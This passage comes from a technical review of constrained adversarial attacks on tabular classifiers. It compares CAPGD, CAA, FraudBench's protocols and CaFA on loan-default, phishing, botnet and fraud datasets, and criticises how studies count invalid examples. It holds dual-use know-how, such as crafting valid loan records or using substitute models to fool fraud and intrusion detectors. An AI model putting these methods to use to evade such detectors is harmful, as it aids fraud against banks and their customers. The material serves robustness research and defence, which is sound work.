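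The researchers tested five neural-network designs on LCLD, URL, CTU-13 and WiDS. WiDS describes 91,713 intensive-care patients with 186 features and 30 linear relations, and the models predict whether each patient will survive. The $L_2$ budget was 0.5 on every dataset, which is larger than the 2021 budget for LCLD but an eighth of the 2021 budget for CTU-13. An invalid example counted as a failed attack.

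CAPGD was compared with C-PGD and LowProFool, the attack introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*. LowProFool concentrates its changes on features that matter little to an expert, and it does not account for relations between features. It left the measured accuracy unchanged in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and lowered it by 0.3 percentage points in the other. C-PGD never lowered accuracy by more than 4.9 points. CAPGD lowered the accuracy of the TabTransformer network on the URL dataset from 93.6 to 10.9 per cent, and that of the RLN network on LCLD from 68.3 to 0.2 per cent.

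A team that tested these models only with LowProFool would have concluded that they were almost perfectly robust. The comparison with C-PGD is less fair, because C-PGD ran for only 10 iterations here, rather than the 1,000 used in the 2021 experiments. But CAPGD also ran for only 10, and it succeeded on every record where either older attack did, plus 6,597 others.

### Gradient and search together

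CAPGD had no effect on any of the five CTU-13 networks, so the researchers combined it with an evolutionary search, MoEvA2 (spelled MOEVA in the 2024 paper), to make the constrained adaptive attack (CAA). CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs MoEvA2 on the records that CAPGD failed to turn into valid adversarial examples. On URL, CAA took 17 seconds for TabTransformer, while MoEvA2 alone took 75.

The table gives each network's accuracy on the class an attacker wants to escape, before and after CAA.

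| Network | LCLD | URL | CTU-13 | WiDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 → 7.9% | 93.6 → 8.9% | 95.3 → 95.3% | 75.5 → 45.9% |
| RLN | 68.3 → 0.0% | 94.4 → 10.8% | 97.8 → 94.0% | 77.5 → 60.9% |
| VIME | 67.0 → 2.4% | 92.5 → 49.5% | 95.1 → 40.8% | 72.3 → 50.3% |
| STG | 66.4 → 53.6% | 93.3 → 58.0% | 95.3 → 95.3% | 77.6 → 63.8% |
| TabNet | 67.4 → 0.4% | 93.4 → 11.0% | 96.1 → 0.0% | 79.7 → 5.3% |

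Each of these successes is a valid example under the written rules. On LCLD, four of the five networks lost almost all their accuracy. The exception, STG, learns to switch off unneeded features, which may leave an attacker with fewer useful ones to change.

Either half of CAA, CAPGD or the evolutionary search, would have understated the models' vulnerability if used alone. On LCLD, the evolutionary search left VIME with 24.1 per cent accuracy, while CAPGD reduced it to 2.6 per cent. On WiDS, CAPGD was the more effective attack against all five networks. On CTU-13, only the evolutionary search had any success. Overall, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where the other attacks failed, and the evolutionary search did so on 953.

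An older search attack called BF* enforces feature types but not relations, yet it lowered TabNet's accuracy on CTU-13 from 96.1 to 13.0 per cent, with invalid examples counted as failed attacks. So an attack can sometimes satisfy the relations without enforcing them, even on a dataset with 360. The paper doesn't report how many features BF* changed, but changing only a few would explain the result. BF* also did slightly better than CAA against STG on LCLD, lowering accuracy to 53.0 per cent, so even CAA's figures are not the lowest possible.

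### Robustness that disappears with a longer search

In the table, CAA lowered RLN's accuracy on botnet detection by less than four points, so a security team might choose RLN for that task. Simonetto and colleagues tested whether such results would hold against an attacker who searched for longer. They varied the number of generations in the evolutionary part of CAA and kept everything else the same. The robust accuracies on CTU-13 were as follows.

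| Network | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

RLN appeared robust because the search stopped too early. Strengthening the attack in other ways would not have revealed this, because RLN stayed at 94.0 per cent when the perturbation budget rose from 0.5 to 5 and when the number of CAPGD iterations rose from 10 to 100. The longer search takes more computation, since the attack creates 100 new records in each generation, or about 100,000 for each original over 1,000 generations.

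TabTransformer and STG resisted the attack. The 360 relations probably aren't what protects them, because the two networks also resisted when the researchers removed most of the rules in various combinations. Even with only the 34 rules that limit the bytes in each packet, CAA reduced TabTransformer's accuracy only to 94.3 per cent and left STG's at 95.3. The two networks may really be hard to fool within this budget, or their predicted probabilities may change too little in response to small alterations to guide the search. With a budget of 5, TabTransformer's accuracy fell to 86.5 per cent, so it has some valid adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

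The default search was also too short for some of the phishing models. On URL, running the search for 1,000 generations lowered VIME from 49.5 to 28.5 per cent and TabNet from 11.0 to 0.3 per cent.

But a longer search can also make the attack less successful. On LCLD, TabTransformer's robust accuracy rose from 7.9 per cent after 100 generations to 10.5 per cent after 1,000. The attack balances three objectives in a population of limited size, and the researchers argue that it sometimes discarded a successful record to make room for others. When they made the population ten times larger, the success rate rose steadily with the number of generations, though the attack took 3.4 times as long.

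A larger perturbation budget caused a similar reversal. STG's robust accuracy on LCLD was 38.5 per cent with a budget of 1 but 48.9 per cent with a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so accuracy rose because the attack got worse at finding adversarial examples, not because the model became safer. The paper warns that boundaries and relations can conflict when the budget is large, which makes invalid examples more likely.

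### Tree models and tabular foundation models

Many banks and security firms use tree models rather than neural networks. Simonetto and colleagues ran the evolutionary part of CAA on random forests and XGBoost models. On LCLD, the forest's accuracy fell from 64.3 to 22.3 per cent and XGBoost's from 68.3 to 9.1. On URL, the forest's fell from 96.2 to 52.7 per cent and XGBoost's from 97.4 to 27.3. The botnet models again lost less accuracy. The forest lost only 3.4 points, in line with the 2021 result, and XGBoost fell from 97.3 to 76.3 per cent.

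Tabular foundation models, a newer alternative, are transformers (a type of neural network) pre-trained on large numbers of artificial tables. For a new task, the user gives the model labelled rows, called the context, along with the row to classify, instead of training it. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, with the same budget of 0.5 and the same default settings for CAA. Each model had a context of up to 10,000 rows. CTU-13 has too many features for these models, so the study covers only LCLD, URL and WiDS.

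| Model | Dataset | Before attack | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% |
| TabPFNv2 | WiDS | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| TabICL | WiDS | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best conventional ones. In their tests on LCLD, for example, STG kept 52.6 per cent accuracy. But the foundation models are close to XGBoost, which kept 10.3 per cent on LCLD, 16.3 on URL and 35.7 on WiDS. XGBoost's URL figure is 11 points lower than in the 2024 paper, despite the same starting accuracy and attack. Neither paper explains the difference, and it is a reason not to rank models on gaps of that size.

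TabICL shows the same pattern on URL as the botnet networks. Its robust accuracy was 82.9 per cent under the gradient attack, the highest of any model in the study, but only 20.2 per cent once the evolutionary search was added. Even that figure may be too high, because robust accuracy on URL more than halved for both foundation models when the researchers increased the search from 50 to 200 generations.

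### Examples made on a different model

All these attacks assume access to the target model's weights or at least its predicted probabilities. An attacker without that access can build a substitute model, attack it, and submit the resulting records to the real target. Obeying the rules doesn't make this any harder, because a loan's validity doesn't depend on which model classifies it.

On LCLD, Djilani and colleagues found that records made to fool VIME reduced TabPFNv2 to 9.9 per cent and TabICL to 8.8. These records were slightly more effective against TabICL than a direct attack, which left it at 10.2. The difference was larger for the LCLD random forest in the 2024 paper. A direct attack left it at 22.3 per cent, but the most effective of the five neural-network substitutes reduced it to 5.3. The direct attack therefore made the forest look much safer than it was, although that attack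 accounted for the constraints and every success was valid.

Adversarial records made on one model can also support a claim that another is robust. When Djilani and colleagues tested STG on LCLD with records made on the other eight models, it still classified at least 59.8 per cent correctly, down from 66.0 per cent without an attack. The same records had reduced several of the other models to below 15 per cent. This suggests that STG's 52.6 per cent accuracy under CAA was not just a result of CAA searching badly on that network.

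## Is it enough to filter out the invalid examples afterwards?

Filtering measures how many examples from one unconstrained attack happen to obey the rules, not how often an attacker who obeys the rules from the start would succeed. On credit data, the two numbers can differ by a factor of several hundred. Studies also treat the discarded examples differently, which can change the success rate even for the same attack and model.

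### One attack, three success rates

Suppose an attack alters 100 records that a model had classified correctly. It flips the prediction for 80 of them, and 8 of those 80 altered records are valid. Of the other 20 altered records, 10 are valid.

| Treatment of invalid examples | Calculation | Success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore validity | 80 of 100 | 80% | 20% |
| Count them as failed attacks | 8 of 100 | 8% | 92% |
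| Drop them from the count | 8 of 18 | 44% | 56% |

The 80 per cent is the raw success rate and the 8 per cent is the valid success rate. The 44 per cent is harder to interpret, because it also depends on how many of the unflipped records are valid. If only 2 of those 20 records had been valid, the same 8 valid adversarial examples would have raised it to 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the relation between the rates:

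$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{valid}) = P(\text{flip}) \cdot \frac{P(\text{valid} \mid \text{flip})}{P(\text{valid})}$$

In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.44. Dropping invalid examples leaves the raw success rate unchanged if flipped records are valid as often as the rest, and lowers it if the changes that flip predictions also tend to break rules. The result cannot be lower than the valid success rate, because both have the same numerator and dropping records can only shrink the denominator.

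Simonetto and colleagues count invalid examples as failed attacks, whereas *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* drops them. Kernel machines classify a record by its similarity to the training records. The study compares two of them, kernel ridge regression and the recursive feature machine, with a neural network on three datasets (Phishing, Bank Marketing and Adult). Its attack, CaFA, derives rules from the data, alters the records with a version of PGD for tables, and then uses a solver to repair records that break the rules. The study reports accuracy before and after the repairs, each time only for the records that comply with the rules.

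Some of the resulting accuracies are higher than without an attack. On Bank Marketing, kernel ridge regression has an accuracy of 89.7 per cent without an attack. Under attack, before the solver's repairs, its accuracy is 89.5 per cent with the smallest budget, 90.5 with the middle one and 91.9 with the largest. On a fixed set of records, a larger budget should not make a well-designed attack less successful. The most likely explanation is that the set of records changed, because accuracy rises if the dropped records include a large share of those the model had misclassified.

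The study doesn't report how many records it dropped, so readers can't convert its figures into valid success rates. Comparisons between its models are also uncertain, because the attack on each model leaves a different set of compliant records. The study concludes that kernel machines are more robust than the network on Phishing and Bank Marketing but less robust on Adult. Yet on Phishing, with the smallest budget and after the solver's repairs, kernel ridge regression had an accuracy of 31.1 per cent, the network 42.0 and the recursive feature machine 63.5. Without the number of dropped records, readers can't tell how much of these gaps comes from the models.

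### An early study of fraud detection

A success rate that ignores validity can also be correct. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) adapted three image attacks to fraud detection at Sony. They tested the attacks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applications, and treated the 300 risky applications as fraud. They attacked an XGBoost model, starting from the 82 risky applications in the test set that it had correctly flagged.

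None of the three attacks worked at first, because the software stopped once the model's risk score fell below 0.5, but the model rejected every application with a score above 0.192. With the correct threshold, all three had a success rate of 100 per cent. However, many of the altered values were impossible, such as a value between 0 and 1 for a yes-or-no feature. Impossible values made up 87.0 per cent of the altered values for HopSkipJump, 47.6 per cent for BoundaryAttack and 1.6 per cent for ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's scores.

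Cartella and colleagues then corrected impossible values during the search and froze four features, including the applicant's age and credit history. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent. Discarding the applications with impossible values afterwards could have removed most of HopSkipJump's successes, even though the model was just as vulnerable to realistic applications.

The test was easy for the attacker, though, because the rules covered types and minimum values but no relations between features, and the attacks minimised the distance from the original application without capping it. In one example, ZOO lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account. As with a change in employment status, an applicant whose account really had that status might be a better risk, and then the model would be right to lower the score.

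The researchers also used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a fraud-detection system in commercial use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and automatically accepted 6, or 13.6 per cent. The paper doesn't disclose the system or its features. The difference between 13.6 and 100 per cent doesn't measure the effect of the rules, because these examples came from a different dataset and had to work on a model that the researchers had not attacked directly.

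### FraudBench's four protocols

Zeng and colleagues designed FraudBench to compare filtering with an attack that obeys the rules as it goes. They kept the data, model and perturbation budget the same and changed only the treatment of constraints:

- **Protocol A** runs an unconstrained attack and keeps every altered record.
- **Protocol B** takes the altered records from A and filters out those that break a rule.
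- **Protocol C1** repairs each record after every step of the attack. On LCLD it recalculates the instalment, and on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov it restores valid categories.
- **Protocol C2** adds a mask to C1 that freezes the features an attacker cannot change, such as credit-bureau records.

PGD changed one loan to 10,800 dollars with an instalment of 312.14 dollars. Protocol A counts this loan as a success if the prediction flips, and B discards it. C1 replaces the instalment with 358.71 dollars and continues the attack from there.

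The main experiments use CAPGD to attack a neural network with two hidden layers. The attack takes ten steps and can change each standardised feature by at most 0.1. The researchers repeated each experiment with three random seeds. They used a tenth of each dataset and kept a fifth of that for testing. This works out to about 26,800 loans for LCLD, 11,800 payments for IEEE-CIS, 25,900 for Sparkov and 5,700 for CCFD.

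Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC). Precision is the share of flagged records that are fraudulent, and recall is the share of fraudulent records that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a record catches more fraud but usually adds false alarms. PR-AUC summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.20 for LCLD (where defaults are treated as fraud), 0.035 for IEEE-CIS and 0.006 for Sparkov.

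| Dataset | No attack | A: unconstrained | B: filtered | C1: repaired | C2: repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |

The filtered column contains little information about robustness, even though its values look reassuring. On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, none of the altered records was valid, so there was no data for computing a PR-AUC on valid ones alone. The reported values equal those without an attack, which suggests that the software replaced each invalid record with the original. This would count invalid examples as failed attacks, whereas the paper describes removing them.

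### Three datasets, three answers

On LCLD, the unconstrained attack did not overstate the damage. A borrower who changed only the permitted features, and kept the instalment correct, could lower the PR-AUC to the same 0.105. This is about as low as the measure can go. If a share $\pi$ of the loans defaulted and a model ranked every one of them below every repaid loan, the PR-AUC would be approximately

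$$1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\ln(1-\pi),$$

which is 0.107 when $\pi$ is 0.2. Because all three attacks reached this floor, their equal scores don't show that they are equally strong, but they do show that the constraints failed to protect the network.

On IEEE-CIS, the PR-AUC was almost the same under C1 as under the unconstrained attack, and the mask brought it nearly back to its value without an attack. The remaining gap of 0.021 is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. Validity may have made a difference, though, because C1 repairs only the categories, and 55 per cent of its altered payments still broke some rule, perhaps the one against negative amounts. Those invalid payments contribute to C1's score of 0.079. Under C2, every altered payment was valid, so the step from C1 to C2 combines the effect of validity with the effect of the mask.

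Sparkov allows a cleaner comparison because all its altered records were valid under both C1 and C2. The unconstrained attack lowered PR-AUC by 0.621. Enforcing validity recovered about 70 per cent of that loss, and the mask recovered another 10 per cent. The remaining 20 per cent is damage an attacker could do with valid changes to the permitted features.

The size of the budget may explain part of Sparkov's recovery. If the columns for a category contain 0 and 1, as the paper's description implies, the attack can lower the active column only to 0.9 and raise another only to 0.1. C1 then sets the highest column back to 1, which always restores the original category. The attacker can therefore never switch to another type of purchase, although a real fraudster can choose what to buy. Sparkov's 11 features become 75 columns after encoding. If state, purchase category and gender are its only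 categorical features, they account for 67 of those columns, and C1 leaves the attacker with only the eight numerical features. An attack that could switch categories might do more damage.

All these scores also come from a harsher setting than ordinary fraud. FraudBench doesn't restrict its attack to fraudulent records, so it can also make genuine payments look suspicious, which a genuine customer has no reason to do.

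### From 3.7 valid flips to 2,832.3

Zeng and colleagues also counted the records that obeyed all the rules in force and whose prediction flipped. The counts below are averages over the three seeds. The percentages are shares of the test set, calculated from the dataset sizes rather than taken from the paper.

| Dataset | B: filtered | C1: repaired | C2: repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 (0.01%) | 2,071.0 (7.7%) | 2,832.3 (10.6%) |
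| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 (0.8%) | 4.3 (0.04%) |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 (0.07%) | 13.0 (0.05%) |

The instalment formula accounts for most of the increase on LCLD. The filter passed only 0.1 per cent of the loans that the unconstrained attack flipped. C1 recalculates the instalment after each step, and 73.2 per cent of the loans it flipped were valid.

The mask raised the number of valid flips without making the attack any better at fooling the network. Dividing the valid flips by their share of all flips gives a total of about 2,829 flips under C1, almost the same as the 2,832 under C2. The share that obeyed the rules rose to 100 per cent. C1's projection on LCLD doesn't repair violations of rules such as the limit on open accounts. Freezing the credit-bureau features probably stopped the attack from breaking these rules, while the amount, income and other permitted features were enough to flip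 about as many predictions.

On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 valid flips under C1 but only 4 under C2. Both counts exclude invalid records, so the drop is evidence that the mask itself took away the changes that fooled the network. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the attacker cannot change the features with most of the predictive information.

Filtering left almost no valid flips on any of the three datasets. For this network, the filtered counts were close to the C2 results on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, but too low by a factor of about 765 on LCLD. A researcher with only the filtered counts could not have told that LCLD was the exception.

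If a bank's system rejects records that break these rules, the filtering in protocol B does estimate how many attacks would get through from someone who uses a standard tool and never adapts it. That estimate doesn't cover a fraudster who learns why the system rejected an application and changes the attack.

Even the counts under C1 and C2 can be too low, because rewriting the instalment to fit the formula is a crude repair. With the gradients from the earlier loan example (+0.4 for the amount and −1.5 for the instalment), the attack keeps pushing the amount up. After one step, the repair raises the scaled instalment by 0.027, and the net effect is to lower the loss by about 0.032. A valid loan of 8,495 dollars, within the earlier budget, would have raised the loss.

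### Rankings of models

Filtering can also change which model appears safest. To compare different types of model, Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. They ran it on the neural network, XGBoost and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. Each cell gives the PR-AUC under protocol A, then under protocol B.

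| Dataset | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 → 0.432 | 0.037 → 0.548 | 0.063 → 0.516 |
| LCLD | 0.121 → 0.305 | 0.179 → 0.360 | 0.139 → 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 → 0.625 | 0.109 → 0.678 | 0.074 → 0.507 |
| CCFD | 0.651 → 0.651 | 0.774 → 0.774 | 0.728 → 0.728 |

On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses completely, with the neural network going from best under the unconstrained attack to worst after filtering. On LCLD, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost, but only by 0.007. On Sparkov, XGBoost stays first and the other two models change places. Nothing changes on CCFD, which has no rules to break.

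These reversals show that the choice of protocol could change which model a bank picks, but the ranking after filtering is not necessarily a better guide to robustness. On the three datasets with rules, the network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores without an attack. If the software also replaced invalid examples with the originals for the other models, protocol B mostly ranks the models by how well they work without an attack. Zeng and colleagues did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so the ranking against an attacker who obeys the rules is unknown.

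The order of the classifiers under unconstrained attacks also depends on which attack is used. On CCFD, XGBoost's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack but 0.002 under HopSkipJump. If HopSkipJump kept to the same perturbation budget, Square Attack missed nearly all of the model's weaknesses. The HopSkipJump results are incomplete and cover only XGBoost, with one seed for LCLD, two for IEEE-CIS and no result for Sparkov.

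### Defences under the same rules

FraudBench tests its defences under C2, except on CCFD, where it uses protocol A. Adversarial training adds altered records to the training data. Input validation clips any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average before it reaches the model. FraudBench includes the ensemble for comparison.

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Input validation | Ensemble |
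|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training gave the best result on all three datasets with rules. On LCLD, the trained network's PR-AUC under attack was slightly higher than the undefended network's PR-AUC with no attack. The paper doesn't give the trained network's own score without an attack, so we can't tell from the table how much the attack still lowered it. The researchers also didn't test the defence with a search-based attack, which might succeed where CAPGD's gradients fail.

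Input validation failed because a change of 0.1 standard deviations rarely takes a value outside a range of three standard deviations. Clipping does alter unusual but genuine records, which may be why it made the results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. The validation also compares each value only with its own average, so it can't detect an instalment that doesn't match the loan.

Under C2, the neural network kept a PR-AUC of 0.412 on IEEE-CIS, which suggested that an attacker restricted to the permitted features could do little. But the ensemble fell to 0.030 under what the paper presents as the same protocol. The ensemble may rely more on features that the attacker can change, or the attack may have been implemented differently for it. CAPGD needs gradients, which the ensemble's XGBoost component doesn't provide, and the paper doesn't explain how the attack worked without them. Until the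 difference is explained, the finding that the mask protects a model on IEEE-CIS applies only to the neural network.

### CAPGD without its constraints

FraudBench describes the unconstrained attack in its protocol A as "unmodified CAPGD", but CAPGD as Simonetto and colleagues published it is a constraint-aware attack. Protocol A probably left out CAPGD's penalties and repairs, since 99.9 per cent of the altered loans were invalid.

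The published results agree. CAPGD still found many valid examples when Simonetto and colleagues removed the repair at each step, lowering the accuracy of two LCLD networks to 5.3 and 17.9 per cent. FraudBench probably uses CAPGD's method of choosing steps but not its constraints, which would make protocol A an improved version of ordinary PGD. C1 would then restore part of what CAPGD already did.

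The comparison between filtering and C2 is still useful because protocol A is unconstrained in practice. But the 3.7 valid flips on LCLD don't measure how well the published attack works. The two studies also differ in their perturbation budgets and in the records attacked.

### How far the FraudBench results extend

FraudBench is a preprint, and three seeds are few for data with so little fraud. Only 0.17 per cent of payments in CCFD are fraudulent, so the test set contains about ten fraudulent payments. Without an attack, the network's PR-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.189 across seeds, more than twice the 0.085 drop caused by the attack. The CCFD results therefore provide little evidence about robustness.

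The limit of ten attack steps may matter less than the lack of a search-based attack. In Simonetto and colleagues' tests, increasing CAPGD from 10 to 100 steps lowered robust accuracy under the combined attack by at most 3.5 percentage points, while a longer evolutionary search broke some networks completely. Zeng and colleagues leave comparisons with the evolutionary search and the combined attack to future work. The 4.3 valid flips on IEEE-CIS and 13.0 on Sparkov therefore reflect only one gradient attack, and a search might find more.

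The rules are also incomplete. For IEEE-CIS, FraudBench checks that categories are valid and that amounts and counts are not negative, but it has no rules relating the dataset's 392 features to each other, so it may count some impossible payments as valid. On LCLD, where the rules include the instalment formula, missing rules would have to rule out nearly all of the 2,832 valid flips to reduce the count to the handful that filtering found.

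## Do domain rules make a classifier harder to attack?

Domain rules make a classifier harder to fool only if they leave some records with no valid adversarial example. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues learned rules from network and phishing data and concluded that models in such domains are inherently more robust. In *CaFA* (2025), Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues attacked a phishing detector under the same type of learned rules and found valid adversarial examples for 87.6 per cent of the records.

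### Fewer possible attacks, but how many safe records?

For the same model and perturbation budget, adding domain rules can lower the share of records that have a valid adversarial example but can't raise it, because an extra rule never makes an invalid change valid.

The size of this set matters little to an attacker, who needs only one change that works. In the loan example, the amount and the instalment can each move by up to 0.05 on the network's scales, so the possible changes fill a square. The instalment formula rules out all of the square except a line segment, but the valid loan of 8,495 dollars lies on that segment. If the network predicts repayment for that loan, the borrower can still fool it.

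Experiments have to establish how many records keep at least one such change, and a weak search will undercount them.

### Learning rules from data

Sheatsley and colleagues point out that only TCP connections have TCP flags, so a UDP record with these flags cannot be genuine. A system that checks for such records could discard them, and they would then pose no risk.

They also argue that the rules leave an attacker few ways to change a record. In preliminary experiments, they made the attack obey the rules at every step and found that some records lay in small, isolated regions of valid values. They concluded that attacks that ignore the rules overestimate the real threat, sometimes by a large margin.

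To obtain the rules, they used an algorithm that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant published in 1984. It starts with every possible rule of a given form and deletes each one that a real record breaks. With two yes-or-no features, $a$ and $b$, there are four candidates:

- $a$ or $b$
- $a$ or not $b$
- not $a$ or $b$
- not $a$ or not $b$

A record in which both features are "no" breaks the first rule, and a record in which both are "yes" breaks the last. If the data contain only these two kinds of record, no record breaks the middle two rules, which together require $a$ and $b$ to be equal.

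For features with more values, each rule lists some values for every feature, and a record obeys the rule if at least one of its features has a listed value. Continuous features must first be binned. The number of values listed per feature determines how strict the surviving rules are. The paper's example has two features with four values each, which gives 16 combinations, four of which appear in the data. Rules that list one value per feature accept seven combinations, and rules that list two accept five. Rules that list three accept only the four in the data, which amounts to memorising the training set.

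Sheatsley and colleagues chose the loosest version, with one value per feature, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible. With ten features, a record breaks such a rule only if all ten values differ from the listed ones. An attack that changes few features will often leave a matching value unchanged, so the record still satisfies the rule.

The bins can also hide errors. Suppose one bin covers loans from 8,000 to 12,000 dollars and another covers instalments from 250 to 400 dollars. PGD's impossible combination of a 10,800 dollar loan and a 312.14 dollar instalment falls into the same bins as the original loan, so it passes every rule that the original passes.

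The method is also hard to apply to wide tables, because the number of candidates is found by multiplying together the number of values each feature can take. For the 47 features of LCLD, even two values each would give about 140 trillion candidates. Sheatsley and colleagues reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their model's accuracy from 77 to 70 per cent. They also used only 10 of the 48 features in a set of 10,000 phishing and legitimate web pages. The algorithm learned 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for the phishing data.

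### Up to 82 per cent invalid, up to 34 per cent restored

The researchers attacked a small neural network on each dataset with PGD. They kept every feature within the range observed for the record's own class so that a disguised attack would remain harmful. A solver then tried to repair each invalid record by changing at most 20 per cent of its features (two in either dataset). It chose the features whose current values satisfied the fewest rules.

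They also designed an attack, the constrained saliency projection (CSP), to produce examples that are easier to repair. At each step, CSP calculates how strongly each feature pushes the model towards the target class and away from the others, then changes only the most influential feature. After the last step, the solver repairs the result.

Up to 82 per cent of PGD's examples broke the learned rules, and at least 60 per cent did so on both datasets after more than ten steps. At most 10 per cent of CSP's examples broke them after ten steps. This difference is to be expected from the loose rules, since PGD changes many features and CSP changes few.

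Repairing PGD's examples restored up to 34 per cent of the phishing model's accuracy, which Sheatsley and colleagues take as evidence that rules add robustness. But they counted every record that was still invalid after the repair as correctly classified, and the solver couldn't repair about 40 per cent of PGD's phishing examples. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues' summary, the other 60 per cent were all valid and misclassified. If that is right, the remaining accuracy came entirely from records that the solver couldn't repair by changing two features. Those records may well have had valid adversarial examples that the repair didn't find.

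With fewer PGD steps, the solver repaired most examples, and the models classified many of the repaired records correctly. But a repair can undo an attack, as it did on LCLD, so these correct classifications are also weak evidence about the models' robustness. CSP avoids the problem of failed repairs because the solver succeeded on nearly all its examples. CSP's valid success rate on the phishing data was 60.0 per cent.

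### A stronger attack under the same type of rules

Ben-Tov and colleagues' system, CaFA, also learns rules, alters a record and then repairs it with a solver. The main difference is in how it alters the record. Its attack, TabPGD, adapts PGD to tables in three ways:

- It scales each step to the range of the feature, so that an address length and a percentage move by comparable amounts.
- It rounds whole-number features during the attack.
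- For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients for each category over all the steps so far and selects the category with the largest total.

The last change lets TabPGD switch categories completely, which the repairs in FraudBench probably prevented. The budget limits changes in numerical features to a thirtieth of their range but doesn't limit changes of category.

An optional extension, CWL0, runs TabPGD repeatedly so that the final example changes fewer features. After each run, it multiplies each feature's change by its gradient, divides by the feature's range, and freezes the feature with the lowest result. The solver then frees as few features as possible, up to half of them.

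The table shows the valid success rates under Valiant's rules, before and after the solver's repairs. The Bank Marketing dataset contains records of clients whom a bank contacted about its services, and the Adult dataset contains records of people with high or low incomes.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank Marketing | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 3.3 → 67.1% | 54.3 → 26.9% | 24.5 → 51.2% |
| TabPGD | 54.7 → 82.5% | 66.9 → 88.5% | 79.0 → 82.7% |
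| TabPGD with CWL0 | 77.7 → 87.6% | 68.2 → 87.8% | 79.9 → 83.2% |

After repairs, replacing PGD with TabPGD raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on the phishing data, 62 on Bank Marketing and 32 on Adult. Adding CWL0 changed it by at most 5 points. Most of the gain therefore comes from handling different types of feature properly. CWL0 helped more before the repairs, at least on the phishing data, because altering fewer features broke fewer rules.

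In the table, PGD's success rate on Bank Marketing fell after the repairs, although a solver should leave examples that are already valid unchanged. The paper doesn't explain the fall, so the 62-point gain may be overstated.

The 60.0 and 87.6 per cent results on the phishing data aren't directly comparable either. Sheatsley and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons, whereas CaFA's had five layers of 128, and CaFA's solver could change more features. When Ben-Tov and colleagues rebuilt the earlier PGD attack, it reached only 32.4 per cent. Their own tuned PGD, which reached 67.1 per cent, is the fairer baseline. Even so, these rules give little protection to a detector that an attacker can fool on 87.6 per cent of records.

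### Missing rules and spurious rules

That result is only as meaningful as the rules behind it. Let $\Lambda$ be the set of records that could really exist. A set of rules $T$ is sound if every record that obeys it could exist, and complete if every record that could exist obeys it:

$$\text{sound: } x \models T \Rightarrow x \in \Lambda \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } x \in \Lambda \Rightarrow x \models T$$

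Missing rules make a rule set unsound. Without the instalment formula, a study would count the 10,800-dollar loan as valid, and its valid success rate would be too high. Spurious rules make a rule set incomplete because they exclude records that an attacker could produce. The valid success rate is then too low. A learned rule set can have both faults.

Sheatsley and colleagues' algorithm correctly learned that a rejected connection transfers no bytes. It also learned a more doubtful rule, that connections with certain errors in the TCP handshake were spread over many destinations. In the data, such connections came almost exclusively from attackers probing a network, so the rule may reflect a habit of those attackers rather than a limit on what network traffic can look like.

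The proof that the method can learn a sound set of rules applies to the strictest version, but the experiments used the loosest. In an example with 16 combinations, the loosest version accepts three that never occur in the data.

Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for better rules in database research and used denial constraints. A denial constraint lists conditions that cannot all hold for a pair of records. For example, one might state that if two loans have the same rate and term, the larger loan cannot have the smaller instalment. PGD's 10,800-dollar loan breaks this rule when paired with the original 10,000-dollar loan, because its instalment is lower.

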